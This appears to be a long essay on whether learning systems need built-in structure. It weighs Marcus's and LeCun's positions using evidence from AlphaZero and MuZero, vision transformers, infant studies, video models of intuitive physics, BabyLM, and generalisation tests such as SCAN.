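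In December 2017, Silver, Hubert and colleagues introduced AlphaZero in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*. They applied it to chess, shogi and Go with almost the same settings for all three. In chess it played Stockfish, a leading program whose makers had supplied measures of king safety and pawn structure, a book of openings and tables of solved endgames. AlphaZero had none of these. It overtook Stockfish after four hours of training, with 5,000 specialised chips generating the practice games, and then lost none of the 100 games in their match. It examined about 80,000 positions a second, while Stockfish examined 70 million.

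Convolution suits Go because the rules are the same all over the board and depend on which points are adjacent. It suits chess less well, because a pawn can advance two squares only from its starting row and a queen can cross the whole board in one move. AlphaZero used it for chess anyway and won. LeCun was right that a built-in assumption is usually wrong somewhere, but here the error did little harm.

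### What "tabula rasa" left out

DeepMind's Go paper lists the domain knowledge built into the program: the rules, including which moves are legal; a scoring system; the input's layout as a 19-by-19 grid; and the fact that rotating or reflecting the board changes nothing. The researchers defined domain knowledge as whatever they would have to replace for the program to learn a different game of the same general type. Tree search is not domain knowledge by that definition, because it also works for chess.

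Marcus counted everything the system had before it began to learn as innate. Programmers had written the search, chosen the convolutional layers, and supplied the rules and the board. He saw the result as a hybrid of deep learning and classical symbol manipulation, close to what he had been recommending. People later had a similar argument about language models that work with proof checkers. Marcus also found it ironic that a supposed blank slate relied on trees, which nativists had long thought innate in language learners. He noted too that one of the paper's authors, Fan Hui, was a European Go champion, but this is a weaker point, since an author's knowledge of Go matters only where it affected the design.

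The AlphaGo Zero paper's figures support Marcus on the importance of search. AlphaGo Zero scored 5,185 on the Elo scale, where a 200-point lead means winning about 75% of games. When the same network played the move it rated highest, without searching, it scored 3,055, slightly below the AlphaGo of 2015. This gap understates the contribution of search, because the network had learned from the moves that search selected.

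Marcus contrasted these programs with DeepMind's earlier Atari system, which he considered closer to a blank slate. In *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2013) tested the first version on seven games. The system was not given the games' rules and did not search ahead. A convolutional network took in the last four screens, shrunk and converted to grey, and estimated the total future reward from each joystick action. The system usually took the action with the highest estimate, sometimes tried a random one, and adjusted its estimates based on the score. It outperformed earlier methods on six of the games and an expert human player on three. The designers had still made some helpful choices, such as supplying four consecutive screens, since a single screen does not show which way a ball is moving.

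Marcus inferred that AlphaGo performed better partly because it had more innate structure. He suspected, without evidence, that DeepMind had tried the Atari system on Go, failed and not reported it. His inference about AlphaGo is reasonable, but the structure it concerns is general machinery for looking ahead, so it gives little support to the items on his list that describe the physical world.

### MuZero learned the rules but kept the search

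Marcus also predicted that DeepMind was unlikely to have the same success if it took out more human knowledge. DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, expected otherwise. He told reporters in October 2017 that AlphaGo Zero could probably learn the rules for itself, but that this would "extend the learning time a lot", according to Nature's *Self-taught AI is best yet at strategy game Go*.

Two years later Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019), in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, introduced MuZero. When AlphaZero considers a move, a hand-written simulator works out the resulting position. MuZero replaces that simulator with three learned functions:

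s₀ = h(observations)

(rₖ, sₖ) = g(sₖ₋₁, aₖ)

(pₖ, vₖ) = f(sₖ)

The function *h* turns the board or screen into a hidden state, which is a large set of numbers. For each imagined action *a*, *g* gives the next hidden state and any immediate reward, *r*. Then *f* gives move probabilities and a score, as in AlphaZero. In training, the program takes a position from a past game, feeds in the next five moves the players made, and compares its predictions at each step with what happened. The hidden state only has to contain what the program needs to predict rewards, good moves and results, so it doesn't have to look like a board.

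AlphaZero's search used the rules of the game to update the position, exclude illegal moves and recognise when a game was over. MuZero learned to search without using the rules for any of these. It still received a list of legal moves for the current position in the actual game, and the game environment still enforced the rules and determined the winner.

MuZero matched AlphaZero in chess and shogi and slightly surpassed it in Go. The same algorithm set a record across 57 Atari games, outscoring the previous best system on 42 of them. The extra learning was modest when measured by the number of positions sampled in training, about 2 billion for MuZero and about 2.9 billion for AlphaZero, although MuZero also had to predict five moves ahead from each position.

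| | Atari system | AlphaGo Zero | AlphaZero | MuZero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rules for looking ahead | None; it does not look ahead | Built in | Built in | Learned |
| Available moves | Given | Given | Given | Given for the real position only |
| Board symmetries | None | Built in | Left out | Left out |
| Tree search | None | Built in | Built in | Built in |
| Convolution | Built in | Built in | Built in | Built in |
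| Form of the input | Last four screens | Grid of stones | Grid of pieces, with extras such as castling rights | Grid of pieces, or recent screens |
| What it learned | The value of each action | Good moves and likely winners | Good moves and likely results | Good moves, likely results and the effects of actions |

From AlphaGo Zero to MuZero, DeepMind built in less and less knowledge of particular games but kept the general machinery. Marcus's prediction was therefore wrong about the rules, the most game-specific item on his list of what DeepMind had supplied. He had also said he would be astonished if a version without convolution or something with a similar function learned Go as well in comparable time. MuZero kept convolution, so it did not test that claim.

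The evidence on search supported Marcus more than he had expected. He had thought search was of little value in Atari games, which players can mostly handle with short-term tactics. Schrittwieser and colleagues tested this on Ms. Pacman by replacing MuZero's search-based training with the kind of learning the Atari system used, keeping the network size and amount of training the same. The altered system improved more slowly and ended with a much lower score. Search mattered less after training, since MuZero played Atari well even when it simply followed the network's first choice.

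MuZero also made progress on the problem of how a machine could learn a world model by observation, which LeCun had called unsolved in 2017. But it learned from rewards in games it could play millions of times, and it avoided the blurred-picture problem because it didn't predict images at all. It was also limited to games without hidden information, which excluded poker.

### Vision transformers and the future of convolution

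All four game programs used convolution, which LeCun guessed in February 2018 might be obsolete in ten years. The first serious challenge came from the transformer, an architecture designed to translate text. *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) applied a transformer to images with as few changes as possible.

The vision transformer cuts a picture of 224 by 224 pixels into 196 square patches and treats each patch like a word, converting it into a list of numbers and adding another list that marks its position. Attention then combines information from all the patches, however far apart they are. The position markers start with no information about the layout of the picture, so the model, unlike a convolutional network, would learn just as well if someone rearranged the patches of every image in the same way.

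After training, patches that were close together or in the same row or column had similar position markers. Some parts of the early layers had learned to attend only to nearby patches, much as convolution does. LeCun had said this should be possible.

The network needed a lot of data to learn this. Vision transformers trained on the 1.3 million images of ImageNet, a standard collection, did worse than convolutional networks of similar size. The researchers then trained both kinds on random samples from a collection of 303 million labelled images. A small transformer did much worse than a convolutional network that took about as long to run when both were trained on 9 million images, but did better when both were trained on 90 million. After training on the full collection, the largest transformer reached 88.55% accuracy on ImageNet, against 87.54% for a large convolutional network, and took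 about a quarter of the computation to train. Across a wider set of models, transformers needed two to four times less computation for the same performance. Dosovitskiy and colleagues concluded that "large scale training trumps inductive bias".

Later work made the second half of that conclusion doubtful. The convolutional networks in the comparison followed a design from 2015, so part of the transformers' advantage may have come from other improvements. *A ConvNet for the 2020s* (2022) reports that a modernised convolutional network matched or outperformed Swin, a transformer of similar size, even after training on a large collection of images. Swin also restricts attention to local windows, which restores some of the built-in structure that the vision transformer had removed.

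The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) argues instead that convolutional networks can copy most of the transformers' improvements only by using more computation, and that newer chips have widened this gap. But Smith, Brock and colleagues tested this in *ConvNets Match Vision Transformers at Scale* (2023) by training a purely convolutional network, NFNet, on about 4 billion labelled images and comparing it with published results for transformers trained on a similar collection.

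| Network | Type | Accuracy on ImageNet | Training cost (thousand chip-core hours) |
|---|---|---|---|
| NFNet-F7+ | Convolutional | 90.3% | 110 |
| ViT-g/14 | Transformer | 90.2% | about 120 |
| SoViT-400m/14 | Transformer | 90.3% | about 130 |
| ViT-G/14 | Transformer | 90.45% | about 280 |

The researchers had tuned NFNet for the chips they used, and they estimated that on an older chip it would take slightly more computing time than the two smaller transformers. The comparison is best described as a tie. The researchers said the result reinforced Sutton's bitter lesson, since computation and data mattered more than the choice between two sensible designs.

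LeCun's guess that convolution might become obsolete has two years left, and so far it is about half right. The best results in vision no longer require convolution, and transformers have taken over much of its work. But convolution still performs as well as transformers at equal compute, so it is hardly obsolete. His explanation of why it might become obsolete has also been only partly right. He said that a network without convolution would do as well but take longer to train. The early vision transformers mainly needed more images, and with enough of them they took less computation. He also expected convolution to become unnecessary once machines could learn without labels, but these transformers learned from hundreds of millions of labelled images. When Dosovitskiy and colleagues tried self-supervised training on a smaller model, it scored 79.9%, four points below the supervised version.

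The largest language models of 2026 use far more computation than any network in these comparisons. Their developers rarely publish controlled tests of one architecture against another, so outsiders can't easily tell whether modest priors of this kind still help at that scale.

### What a transformer builds in

Language offered a better opportunity for domain-specific structure, because linguists had a detailed theory of it. A tree-structured network puts part of that theory into its design. It first needs a parse of the sentence. For "the dog chased the cat", it combines "the" and "cat", then combines the result with "chased", and finally combines that with "the dog". Each step uses the same formula:

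phrase = g(W[left part; right part] + b)

The weights *W* are the same for every pair, so the network can in principle handle a clause inside a clause by applying the formula again. But every sentence needs a tree, and a mistake in the tree affects all the steps above it. This may be one reason for the mixed results that Manning acknowledged.

A transformer has no built-in tree structure for sentences. In "the dog that chased the cat ran off", it can pass information directly from "dog" to "ran", and training determines whether it does. The transformer still has a good deal of other built-in structure.

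| Built-in feature | The assumption behind it |
|---|---|
| Text cut into tokens (words or pieces of words), each with a position | These are useful units, and their order matters |
| The same weights at every position | A computation that helps in one part of a text will help in others |
| Attention | Useful information may be far away, and its content shows whether it is relevant |
| Connections that add each layer's output to its input | A layer should revise the result so far, not start again |
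| A fixed number of layers | A limited number of steps is enough to produce each token |

The position markers matter because attention alone ignores order. Without them, a transformer in which every word can attend to every other could not distinguish "Alice paid Bob" from "Bob paid Alice". Models that generate text also restrict each token to using only the ones before it.

None of these features is defined in terms of nouns, clauses, objects or causes. In Marcus's formula, a transformer has substantial innate algorithms and formats of representation but almost no innate knowledge. It does have one item on his list, a form of translational invariance, because it uses the same weights at every position.

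Tree-structured networks are awkward to run on chips that do the same operation on many inputs at once, because every sentence has a different tree, while a transformer can process all the words of a training text together. A design with less accurate built-in assumptions can outperform a more accurate one if it makes much better use of the available hardware, which is close to Sutton's argument. The success of transformers therefore doesn't prove that the linguists' trees were wrong.

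### What the structure was good for

Arguments about these systems often treat three claims as one: that a learner needs some built-in structure, that it needs structure specific to its subject, and that structure reduces the data it needs.

Some structure is clearly necessary, and the choice of structure can matter a great deal. For AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind trained four networks on the same set of games. Replacing the older convolutional design with a residual one, in which layers add to earlier results, raised the program's rating by over 600 Elo points. Using one network instead of two for moves and scores added about 600 more. A player with a 600-point lead wins about 97% of games. Neither change contained any knowledge of Go. David Silver, who led the work, told Nature that "algorithms matter much more than either computing or data available". Taken literally, his claim contradicts the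 bitter lesson, but both changes were general improvements of the kind Sutton wanted researchers to look for.

At the other extreme is image-GPT, a transformer that worked on individual pixels. *On the Bias Against Inductive Biases* (2021) describes it as dropping most, if not all, of the usual assumptions about images and relying on its enormous size to learn them. Its best accuracy on ImageNet was 72%. It learned without labels, so this figure isn't directly comparable with the vision transformer's 88.55%, but such a bare design was clearly an inefficient way to learn about images.

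The evidence for domain-specific structure is much weaker. The transformer, designed for translation, also worked on photographs, and one algorithm, MuZero, learned 57 video games and three board games. Marcus had expected that handling both kinds of game would require a broader set of innate machinery than either the earlier Atari system or AlphaZero used. MuZero had more general-purpose machinery than the Atari system but less built-in knowledge of particular games than AlphaZero.

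AlphaZero's learning method was general, but each network it trained was specialized for one game. *Learning to Play* (2026) notes that a network trained for shogi cannot play Go well. A person who knows chess brings some of that knowledge to shogi, and Marcus was right that these programs did not. He also warned that machinery sufficient for one kind of task may not be enough for others. Success in sixty games therefore doesn't show that general intelligence needs no domain-specific structure, though it does put more of the burden of proof on those who say it does.

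Structure most clearly helps by saving data. The vision transformer's results with 9 million and 90 million images are the best evidence, because the same two designs changed places as the data grew. Go points the same way. Knowing the board's symmetries turns each position into as many as eight training examples. AlphaZero gave up that knowledge and still beat the three-day version of AlphaGo Zero by 60 games to 40, but it had played 21 million practice games, compared with 4.9 million. (The two programs differed in other ways too, so the symmetries explain only part of this.)

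It is less certain whether the saving disappears with enough data. Dosovitskiy and colleagues found that adding a convolutional network to the front of a transformer helped small models but made no difference to large ones. *CoAtNet* (2021), which combined convolution and attention in a different way, reached 90.88% on ImageNet after training on about 3 billion images, slightly above the best pure vision transformer of the time. This small gain suggests that a well-placed prior can still help when data is plentiful.

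A system with little data on a task does not always need built-in structure either, because it can learn from data about other things. Dosovitskiy and colleagues tested their large pre-trained networks on 19 new tasks, some involving medical or satellite images, with only 1,000 examples each. The best transformer averaged 77.6% and the convolutional network 76.3%, a difference well within the variation between runs. Pre-training on 303 million other images made up for the transformer's weaker built-in assumptions. Built-in structure is therefore most valuable where related data is also scarce, as it might be for a robot with a new kind of sensor.

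## Whether a learner with little built in can acquire what infants know

Infants learn quickly from little data, which was the nativists' main evidence in these debates that a learner needs built-in structure. Several of the ten items Marcus proposed at NYU came from Elizabeth Spelke's research on what infants understand about objects and places. If a network could acquire the same understanding from a child's experience, there would be much less reason to build it in.

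### Core knowledge and looking times

Spelke's core knowledge hypothesis is that certain mental systems, such as those for objects, number and other agents, are innate or develop very early. The system for objects includes the expectations that an object continues to exist when it is out of sight (permanence), moves along an unbroken path (continuity) and cannot pass through another solid object (solidity). Garrido, Ballas and colleagues (2025) note in *Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos* that researchers have also found a basic grasp of the physical world in other primates, crows and chicks, which suggests that it evolved long ago.

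Infants cannot describe their expectations, so psychologists measure how long they look at things. In a violation-of-expectation experiment, an infant sees two events that differ in one respect. For example, a ball rolls behind a screen, and when the screen lifts, the ball is either there or gone. If infants look longer when the ball is gone, the experimenters infer that the infants expected it to be there. Infants might also look longer at one scene because it is prettier, so experimenters usually first show them similar scenes until the novelty wears off.

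These experiments are better evidence of what infants know than of how they came to know it. A five-month-old who expects hidden objects to persist has been awake for roughly 1,500 hours and could have learned this. The evidence for innateness is stronger when an ability appears before any relevant experience. Marcus cites a 2017 study in which fetuses late in pregnancy distinguished upright faces from upside-down ones.

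### Marcus's experiment with seven-month-olds

Marcus's best-known infant study, published in *Science* in 1999, was about rules. He and three colleagues played seven-month-olds two minutes of synthesised three-syllable "sentences". Some infants heard an ABB pattern, such as "ga ti ti" and "li na na", and others heard ABA, such as "ga ti ga". The infants then heard sentences made entirely of new syllables, such as "wo fe fe" and "wo fe wo". Each sentence played from a speaker behind a flashing light, and the researchers timed how long the infant looked at the light.

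Infants looked for an average of 9.0 seconds when the pattern was unfamiliar and 6.3 seconds when it was familiar, and 15 of the 16 infants showed this preference. A second experiment used syllables chosen so that infants could not rely on sequences of particular sounds, such as voiced and unvoiced consonants. Infants might also have noticed only that ABB contains an immediate repetition and ABA does not, so a third experiment compared ABB with AAB, which both contain one. Both experiments gave similar results. Since the test syllables were new, infants could not have succeeded by learning which syllables tend to follow which. Marcus concluded that they had learned a relationship between variables, such as "the third item is the same as the second".

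He also reported that a simple recurrent network, a popular model of language learning, failed the task. The network had a separate input unit for each word. In gradient descent, the change in a weight is proportional to the activity of the unit it comes from. The unit for "wo" is inactive throughout training on "ga" and "ti", so the weights from that unit never change and the network learns nothing about "wo".

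Supporters of neural networks replied quickly. *Modelling Identity Rules with Neural Networks* (2018) cites simulations by several groups, including one by Thomas Shultz and Alan Bale that reported "rule-like behavior without explicit rules and variables". One remedy is to describe each syllable by features of its sound, so that a new syllable activates units that have already learned something. Marcus had partly anticipated this in his second experiment, where voicing varied in the test syllables but not in the ones infants had heard before. Jeffrey Elman instead trained a network to judge whether each syllable matched the previous one, then gave it the infants' task. Marcus objected that whoever supplied the right answers in the earlier training was already applying the rule.

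The objection is right about what Elman's network was given, but the infants had also been listening for seven months before they were tested, and they may have learned to notice repetition in that time. The simulations showed that a network could do the task without built-in variables if it had some other way to detect sameness, but they did not show how infants detect it.

Later studies cast doubt on whether infants reliably learn abstract rules. Rabagliati, Ferguson and Lew-Williams (2018), in *The profile of abstract rule learning in infancy*, combined 63 experiments on 1,318 infants. The average effect was 0.25 standard deviations, compared with 1.13, 0.76 and 1.19 in Marcus's three experiments. Geambașu, Spit and colleagues (2022), in *Robustness of the rule-learning effect in 7-month-old infants*, closely repeated the original study at several centres and found no difference in looking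 time.

The largest test came in September 2026. In *ManyBabies 3*, Visser, Geambasu and colleagues (2026) tested 839 infants aged 5 to 12 months in 30 laboratories and analysed data from 650, using new syllables designed to suit many languages. They found strong evidence of no effect, and 30 of the 31 samples showed no sign of rule learning. Age, growing up with more than one language, and the method of measuring attention made no significant difference.

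A null result in looking times does not prove that infants learned nothing. In earlier studies, some groups preferred the new pattern and others the familiar one, so an infant could detect a pattern without showing the expected preference. But the same reasoning would make a positive result hard to interpret. People plainly learn abstract rules at some age. The 1999 study mattered because it seemed to show that they do so at seven months after two minutes of listening, and it can no longer support that claim.

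### Learning words from one child's camera

A more direct way to test nativist claims is to train a network on roughly what a child sees and hears. If the network learns something that nativists consider innate, then a system with as much built in as the network has can learn it from that experience. This would undercut the argument that the knowledge must be innate because experience could not supply it. It would not show that infants learn it the same way, or that they learn it at all, since they could be born with knowledge that can also be learned.

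In 2024 Wai Keen Vong and colleagues reported an experiment of this kind in *Science*. They trained a neural network on 61 hours of video from a camera that one child wore from time to time between the ages of 6 and 25 months, along with transcripts of what people said to the child. One part of the network turned a video frame into a list of numbers, and another did the same for an utterance. Training made the two lists more alike when the frame and the utterance came from the same moment, and less alike otherwise. Given a word such as "ball" and four pictures, the network chose the right picture about 62% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing.

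The network had a convolutional vision system and was trained on the assumption that people tend to talk about what is in view. It had no built-in concept of an object and no built-in assumption that a new word names a whole object rather than its colour. This seems a modest amount of structure for learning what "ball" means, though matching common nouns to pictures is only a small part of learning a language. *On the robustness of modeling grounded word learning* (2025) extended the approach to all three children in the same collection of recordings, SAYCam, using automatic transcription to obtain seven times as much data.

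Parents often name things that are out of view or hidden in clutter. To deal with this, the system in *Objects Before Words* (Silva, Gebreselasie and colleagues, 2026) divides each frame into candidate objects, follows each one over a short period, and matches what was said to the whole set. In effect, this builds the first item on Marcus's list, a representation of objects, into a learner that otherwise works much like Vong's.

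### Video models and intuitive physics

Garrido and colleagues, who included LeCun, tested Spelke's object principles on V-JEPA, a video model based on his joint-embedding design. During training, the model sees a video with parts hidden. An encoder, *f*, turns the visible part into a representation, and a predictor, *p*, uses this to predict the representation of the hidden part. The loss is the distance between the prediction and the real thing:

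L = | p(f(visible part)) − f̄(hidden part) |

Here f̄ is a second copy of the encoder whose weights slowly follow those of *f*. If both copies were trained together, they could reach a perfect score by giving every video the same representation. Because the model predicts representations rather than pixels, it can leave out unpredictable details, which avoids much of the blurring in LeCun's earlier video models.

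The researchers then ran a violation-of-expectation test. They showed the trained model a possible and an impossible version of the same event and treated its prediction error as surprise. The model was right if its error was larger for the impossible version, so guessing would score 50%. V-JEPA scored 98% on the IntPhys test, 66% on GRASP and 62% on InfLevel, which Marcus had helped to create. Untrained versions of the network scored about 51% on IntPhys. A version trained on only 128 hours of video still scored over 70% on each IntPhys property.

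Garrido and colleagues concluded that an understanding of intuitive physics does not require hardwired core knowledge. That is a fair conclusion for object permanence in simple scenes, because V-JEPA had a transformer's general structure and a training task but no built-in knowledge of objects. However, it scored close to chance on solidity and collisions, which infants are also supposed to understand. The researchers also set how much of each video the model saw to whatever gave the best score. And the version trained on 128 hours of video went through them about 2,000 times, far more repetition than any child gets.

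Many of the same researchers soon released a harder test, *IntPhys 2* (Bordes, Garrido and colleagues, 2025), which uses realistic scenes, moving cameras and longer periods in which objects are out of sight. Each scene has four versions. For example, a ball rolls down a path with or without a brick in the way, and it either changes course or carries on. Carrying on is impossible only when the brick is there, so a model cannot succeed just by always rating one kind of movement as more plausible. The table gives the percentage of correct answers, with 50% expected from guessing.

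| | IntPhys | IntPhys 2 |
|---|---|---|
| V-JEPA | 98.3 | 53.8 |
| V-JEPA 2, trained on more video | 87.2 | 57.5 |
| Cosmos, another video predictor | 85.4 | 49.4 |
| VideoMAEv2, which predicts pixels | 59.4 | 53.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, a language model that accepts video | 56.4 | 55.6 |
| People | not given | 96.4 |

Part of the drop may be due to memory. V-JEPA takes in only three or four seconds of video at a time, so something's absence cannot raise its prediction error once the frames that showed it are outside that window. The network might also contain the relevant information without its prediction error reflecting it. Researchers check for this by training a simple classifier on the network's internal representations. *The Invisible Hand of Physics* (2026) did so for several video generators and encoders, and all scored between about 55% and 68% on IntPhys 2.

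Prediction error also may not measure surprise about physics. Hristov, Slavov and Vasilev (2026), in *When Does Latent Prediction Error Support Physical Surprise Claims*, made videos in which a ball falls towards either a solid platform or a gap, and then either stops at that height or keeps falling. V-JEPA 2's average error was higher when the ball stopped, whether or not there was anything to stop it, so the error depended on how the ball moved and not on whether the movement was possible. Xu and Cai (2026), in *Probing Where Surprise Happens*, found a related problem in a V-JEPA model at an early stage of training on children's head-camera video. Measuring error over the whole scene and measuring it only where the violation happened led to different verdicts on 28.7% of video pairs. The disagreement was much smaller by the end of training.

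Psychologists have spent decades ruling out explanations like these for infants' looking times, but similar work on video models has only just begun. The result on IntPhys is therefore weaker evidence against core knowledge than it seemed in early 2025. The failures on IntPhys 2 are not strong evidence for core knowledge either, because other models might still learn what these did not.

### Does a child's view of the world help?

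In *Learning Intuitive Physics May Require More than Visual Data*, Su, LeGris and colleagues (2025) tested whether video from a child's viewpoint teaches a model physics better than the tutorials and sports clips on the internet. They trained a V-JEPA model on SAYCam, 472 hours of video recorded from the viewpoints of three children, and it scored 50% on IntPhys 2, which is chance. In their tests, V-JEPA 2 scored 52% after training on 1.73 million hours, and a model trained on 128 hours of instructional video scored 54%. Neither a child's viewpoint nor thousands of times more video made much difference. Su and colleagues suggest that learning physics may require acting as well as watching, since a child who drops a spoon knows which movement made it fall. They also note that SAYCam covers only a small part of what the three children saw.

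Changing the learner brought more success. In *Zero-shot World Models Are Developmentally Efficient Learners*, Aw, Kotar and colleagues (2026) trained a network on 868 hours of head-camera video from 34 children, about three months of waking life. The network receives one full frame and only 10% of a frame from a fraction of a second later, and it predicts the rest of the later frame. The full frame shows what things look like, and the few visible patches show how they have moved, so the network learns to separate appearance from motion.

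To find an object, the researchers take a still image and pretend that one small patch has moved. The network predicts what else would move with it, and the researchers count everything that moves together as one object. They use similar procedures to estimate motion and depth. The system judged which of two points was further away with over 90% accuracy, where guessing would give 50%. It approached 100% on most of the researchers' own short physics tests, such as predicting what happens to an object when a hand removes the one beneath it. A V-JEPA 2 model trained on the same children's video did much worse on those tests. Training on 132 hours of video from a single child gave similar results on most tasks.

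The physics tests were fairly easy, because a prediction counted as correct if it was closer to the real outcome than a picture in which nothing had changed. They covered a fraction of a second and did not test object permanence. But the results on depth and on finding objects are impressive for so little data. Those results depended on built-in structure, since performance fell substantially when the researchers hid equal shares of both frames rather than unequal shares.

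Both sides can cite this system as support. Its network learned from video which parts of a scene move together, as LeCun would hope. But people wrote the procedure for finding objects, and it assumes that an object is whatever moves together, which is close to one of Spelke's principles. Aw and colleagues call their position "architectural nativism". The system's designers supplied an architecture, a learning method and instructions for using what it learns, and the system learned the rest from experience. That is more built-in structure than LeCun asked for at NYU, but much less than a list of facts about the physical world.

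Larger models trained mostly on text have been slow to pick up core knowledge. In *Core Knowledge Deficits in Multi-Modal Language Models*, Li, Gao and colleagues (2024) tested 230 models that accept images to see how well they handled 12 basic concepts from developmental psychology. The models did worse on these concepts than on more advanced abilities, and their scores on the concepts rose less with model size, or not at all. In January 2026, *BabyVision* reported that the best model tested, Gemini 3 Pro Preview, was still about 20% behind six-year-olds on visual puzzles that need little language. These models had much more data than any child, so a lack of data probably didn't hold them back.

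### A child's worth of text

Nativists' most insistent argument that experience is not enough concerns language. The BabyLM competitions test this by limiting how much text a model may learn from. *Call for Papers* (Warstadt, Choshen and colleagues, 2023) set limits of 10 million and 100 million words. The larger limit is roughly the most that a child needs to acquire a language. Entrants could choose the network's design and training method, and could train it on the same text repeatedly.

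The first round of the BabyLM Challenge drew over 30 entries. Warstadt, Mueller and colleagues (2025) report in *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* that the best of them outperformed models trained on trillions of words. The overall winner was a modified transformer with nothing specific to grammar in its design. After training on 100 million words, it chose the grammatical sentence from a pair about 85% of the time. Guessing would give 50%, and individual people score just under 90%.

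This is a serious problem for the claim that children hear too little to learn grammar without innate knowledge of it, but less of a problem for the claim that they have such knowledge. The winner was also trained on its text many more times than a child hears any sentence, and choosing between two sentences is easier than holding a conversation.

Commercial models use far more text. Warstadt and colleagues estimated that language models typically train on 1,000 to 10,000 times as much language as a child receives, and the gap has since grown. Alibaba reported training Qwen3, released in 2025, on about 36 trillion tokens, which is perhaps 25 trillion words, or 250,000 times the larger BabyLM limit. The gap in video is smaller. A person awake ten hours a day would need about 470 years to watch the 1.73 million hours used to train V-JEPA 2, while infants show some grasp of object permanence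 before their first birthday.

These ratios overstate how inefficient the models are, because Qwen3 learned from text in 119 languages and covers far more subjects than any child knows. A child also gets information from sight, touch and movement that word counts leave out. Even so, current methods need much more data than people do to reach some of the same abilities.

### What the genome can hold

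The neuroscientist Anthony Zador thinks this comparison leaves out most of a child's training. *A critique of pure learning* (Zador, 2019) argues that animals do so well soon after birth because much of their behaviour is innate. A colt walks within hours, and spiders are born ready to hunt. Different species of deer mice dig burrows of different shapes, and pups raised by another species still dig the burrows of their biological parents. In Zador's view, evolution is an outer loop of learning that has run for hundreds of millions of years, an animal's own experience is a short inner loop, and training a neural network has to do the work of both.

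Zador also calculated how much the outer loop can pass on. The human brain has about 10¹¹ neurons with at least 1,000 connections each, or 10¹⁴ connections. Naming one neuron out of 10¹¹ takes log₂(10¹¹), or about 37 bits, so a complete list of connections would need

10¹⁴ × 37 = 3.7 × 10¹⁵ bits

The genome's 750 megabytes amount to 6 × 10⁹ bits, about 600,000 times too few for a wiring diagram of the brain. Like Mitchell, Zador concludes that the genome must instead contain rules for wiring a brain. He calls the limit on the genome's size the genomic bottleneck and suggests that it may be useful, because rules that have to be short are more likely to work in new situations.

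Marcus can cite Zador's examples, since the animals in them are nothing like blank slates. Rats, for instance, are born ready to form maps of places, although they have to learn each map. The genomic bottleneck favours the small, general priors Bengio wanted. It also helps LeCun a little, because most of the detail in an adult brain cannot have come from the genome.

But the bottleneck does not rule out core knowledge. One per cent of the genome could store about 7.5 megabytes, as much as several thousand pages of text, and Spelke's principles about objects take up a few lines. The genome would have to express them as instructions for growing neurons, though, and nobody knows how long those instructions would be. Aw and colleagues believe that procedures like theirs for finding objects would be short enough to fit.

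## Whether neural networks generalise beyond their training data

Marcus's simplest evidence that networks need more structure came from an experiment he published in 1998, in which a small network learned to copy binary numbers. In the version in *The Next Decade in AI*, the training examples are 0010, 1000, 1010 and 0100. The trained network correctly copies 1110, 1100 and 0110, which were not among the training examples, but it returns 1110 when given 1111.

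The training numbers are even, so in binary they all end in 0. The network has one output unit for each digit, each with its own weights. The last unit's correct output is 0 in every example. Suppose its output is 1/(1 + e^(−z)), where z is the weighted sum of its inputs plus a constant. If z starts at 0, the output is 0.5, which is too high, so gradient descent lowers the constant and the weights from any active units. By the time z reaches −5, the output is below 0.01, and no training example has raised it.

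The last input digit can't correct this. It is 0 throughout training, and weights from an inactive unit never change, which is also why Marcus's network for the infant experiment learned nothing about "wo". When the last digit is 1 for the first time, its connections still have their random starting values, and the output stays close to 0. The other three output units have learned to copy, but nothing they learned carries over to the fourth. Marcus found that adding hidden units or layers made no difference. (One row of his table, in which 1101 produces 1110, doesn't fit this explanation and looks like a slip for 1100.)

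The network's answer is logically consistent with its training examples, because "copy the first three digits and write 0" fits them as well as "copy every digit" does. People choose the second rule because they assume that all the digits work alike, and that assumption is a prior. A designer can build it into the network by making the output units share their weights, as in convolution. If each output is w times its own input digit plus b, training on the first three digits sets w to 1 and b to 0, and the network then copies the fourth digit correctly too. Marcus accepted that the result depends heavily on how one sets up the problem and that this case is easy to fix, but he worried that the same failure would recur wherever nobody had thought to supply the right assumption.

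Bengio shared the worry. In his 2020 slides, he put generalisation outside the training distribution at the top of his list of what deep learning lacked for human-level AI, and he meant his modules and causal models to help with it. LeCun complained more often about how many examples networks needed, but the Turing lecture he wrote with Bengio and Hinton also lists poor robustness to changes in distribution among the field's main problems.

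### Learning to "jump twice"

A few weeks after the New York debate, Lake and Baroni's *Generalization without Systematicity* (2017) showed that much larger networks had a similar weakness. Baroni worked at LeCun's AI laboratory at Facebook. Their test, SCAN, uses an invented language of 13 words for commanding an agent with six possible actions. The network reads a command and writes out the actions. "Jump left" means turn left, then jump. "Jump around right" means turn right and jump, four times over. "Twice" and "thrice" repeat an action, and "and" and "after" join two commands. Each of the 20,910 possible commands has exactly one correct response, so a learner that understands the words and the rules can carry out all of them.

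Lake and Baroni tried 180 configurations of recurrent networks on each version of the test. They varied which commands they held back from training.

| What the network had to handle after training | Best score |
|---|---|
| A random fifth of all the commands | 99.8% |
| Commands needing 24 to 48 actions, after training on up to 22 | 20.8% |
| "Turn left" in combinations, after seeing that command only on its own | 90.3% |
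| "Jump" in combinations, after seeing it only on its own | 1.2% |

The networks did generalise. One that Lake and Baroni trained on a random 4% of the commands got about 93% of the rest right. But Marcus cared about the case in the last row of the table, since a person who knows "run", "run twice" and "jump" can work out "jump twice".

"Turn left" was easier because the action of turning left also occurs in commands such as "walk left", so the training data included it in many combinations. The action of jumping appeared there only as the response to the single word "jump". Lake and Baroni measured how similar the network's representations of the commands were, on a scale where 1 means that two representations point in the same direction. "Run" scored 0.73 with "look", but "jump" scored no higher than 0.15 with any other command. The network therefore had no basis for treating jumping like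 running or looking.

The network did better when its training included some commands combining "jump" with other words. With 8 different commands of this kind, it got 38.3% of the remaining ones right, and with 32 it got 88.4%. A system that had learned the rule would not improve gradually in this way. Despite the high score on "turn left", one network could not carry out "jump right and turn left", though it could carry out "jump right and turn left twice".

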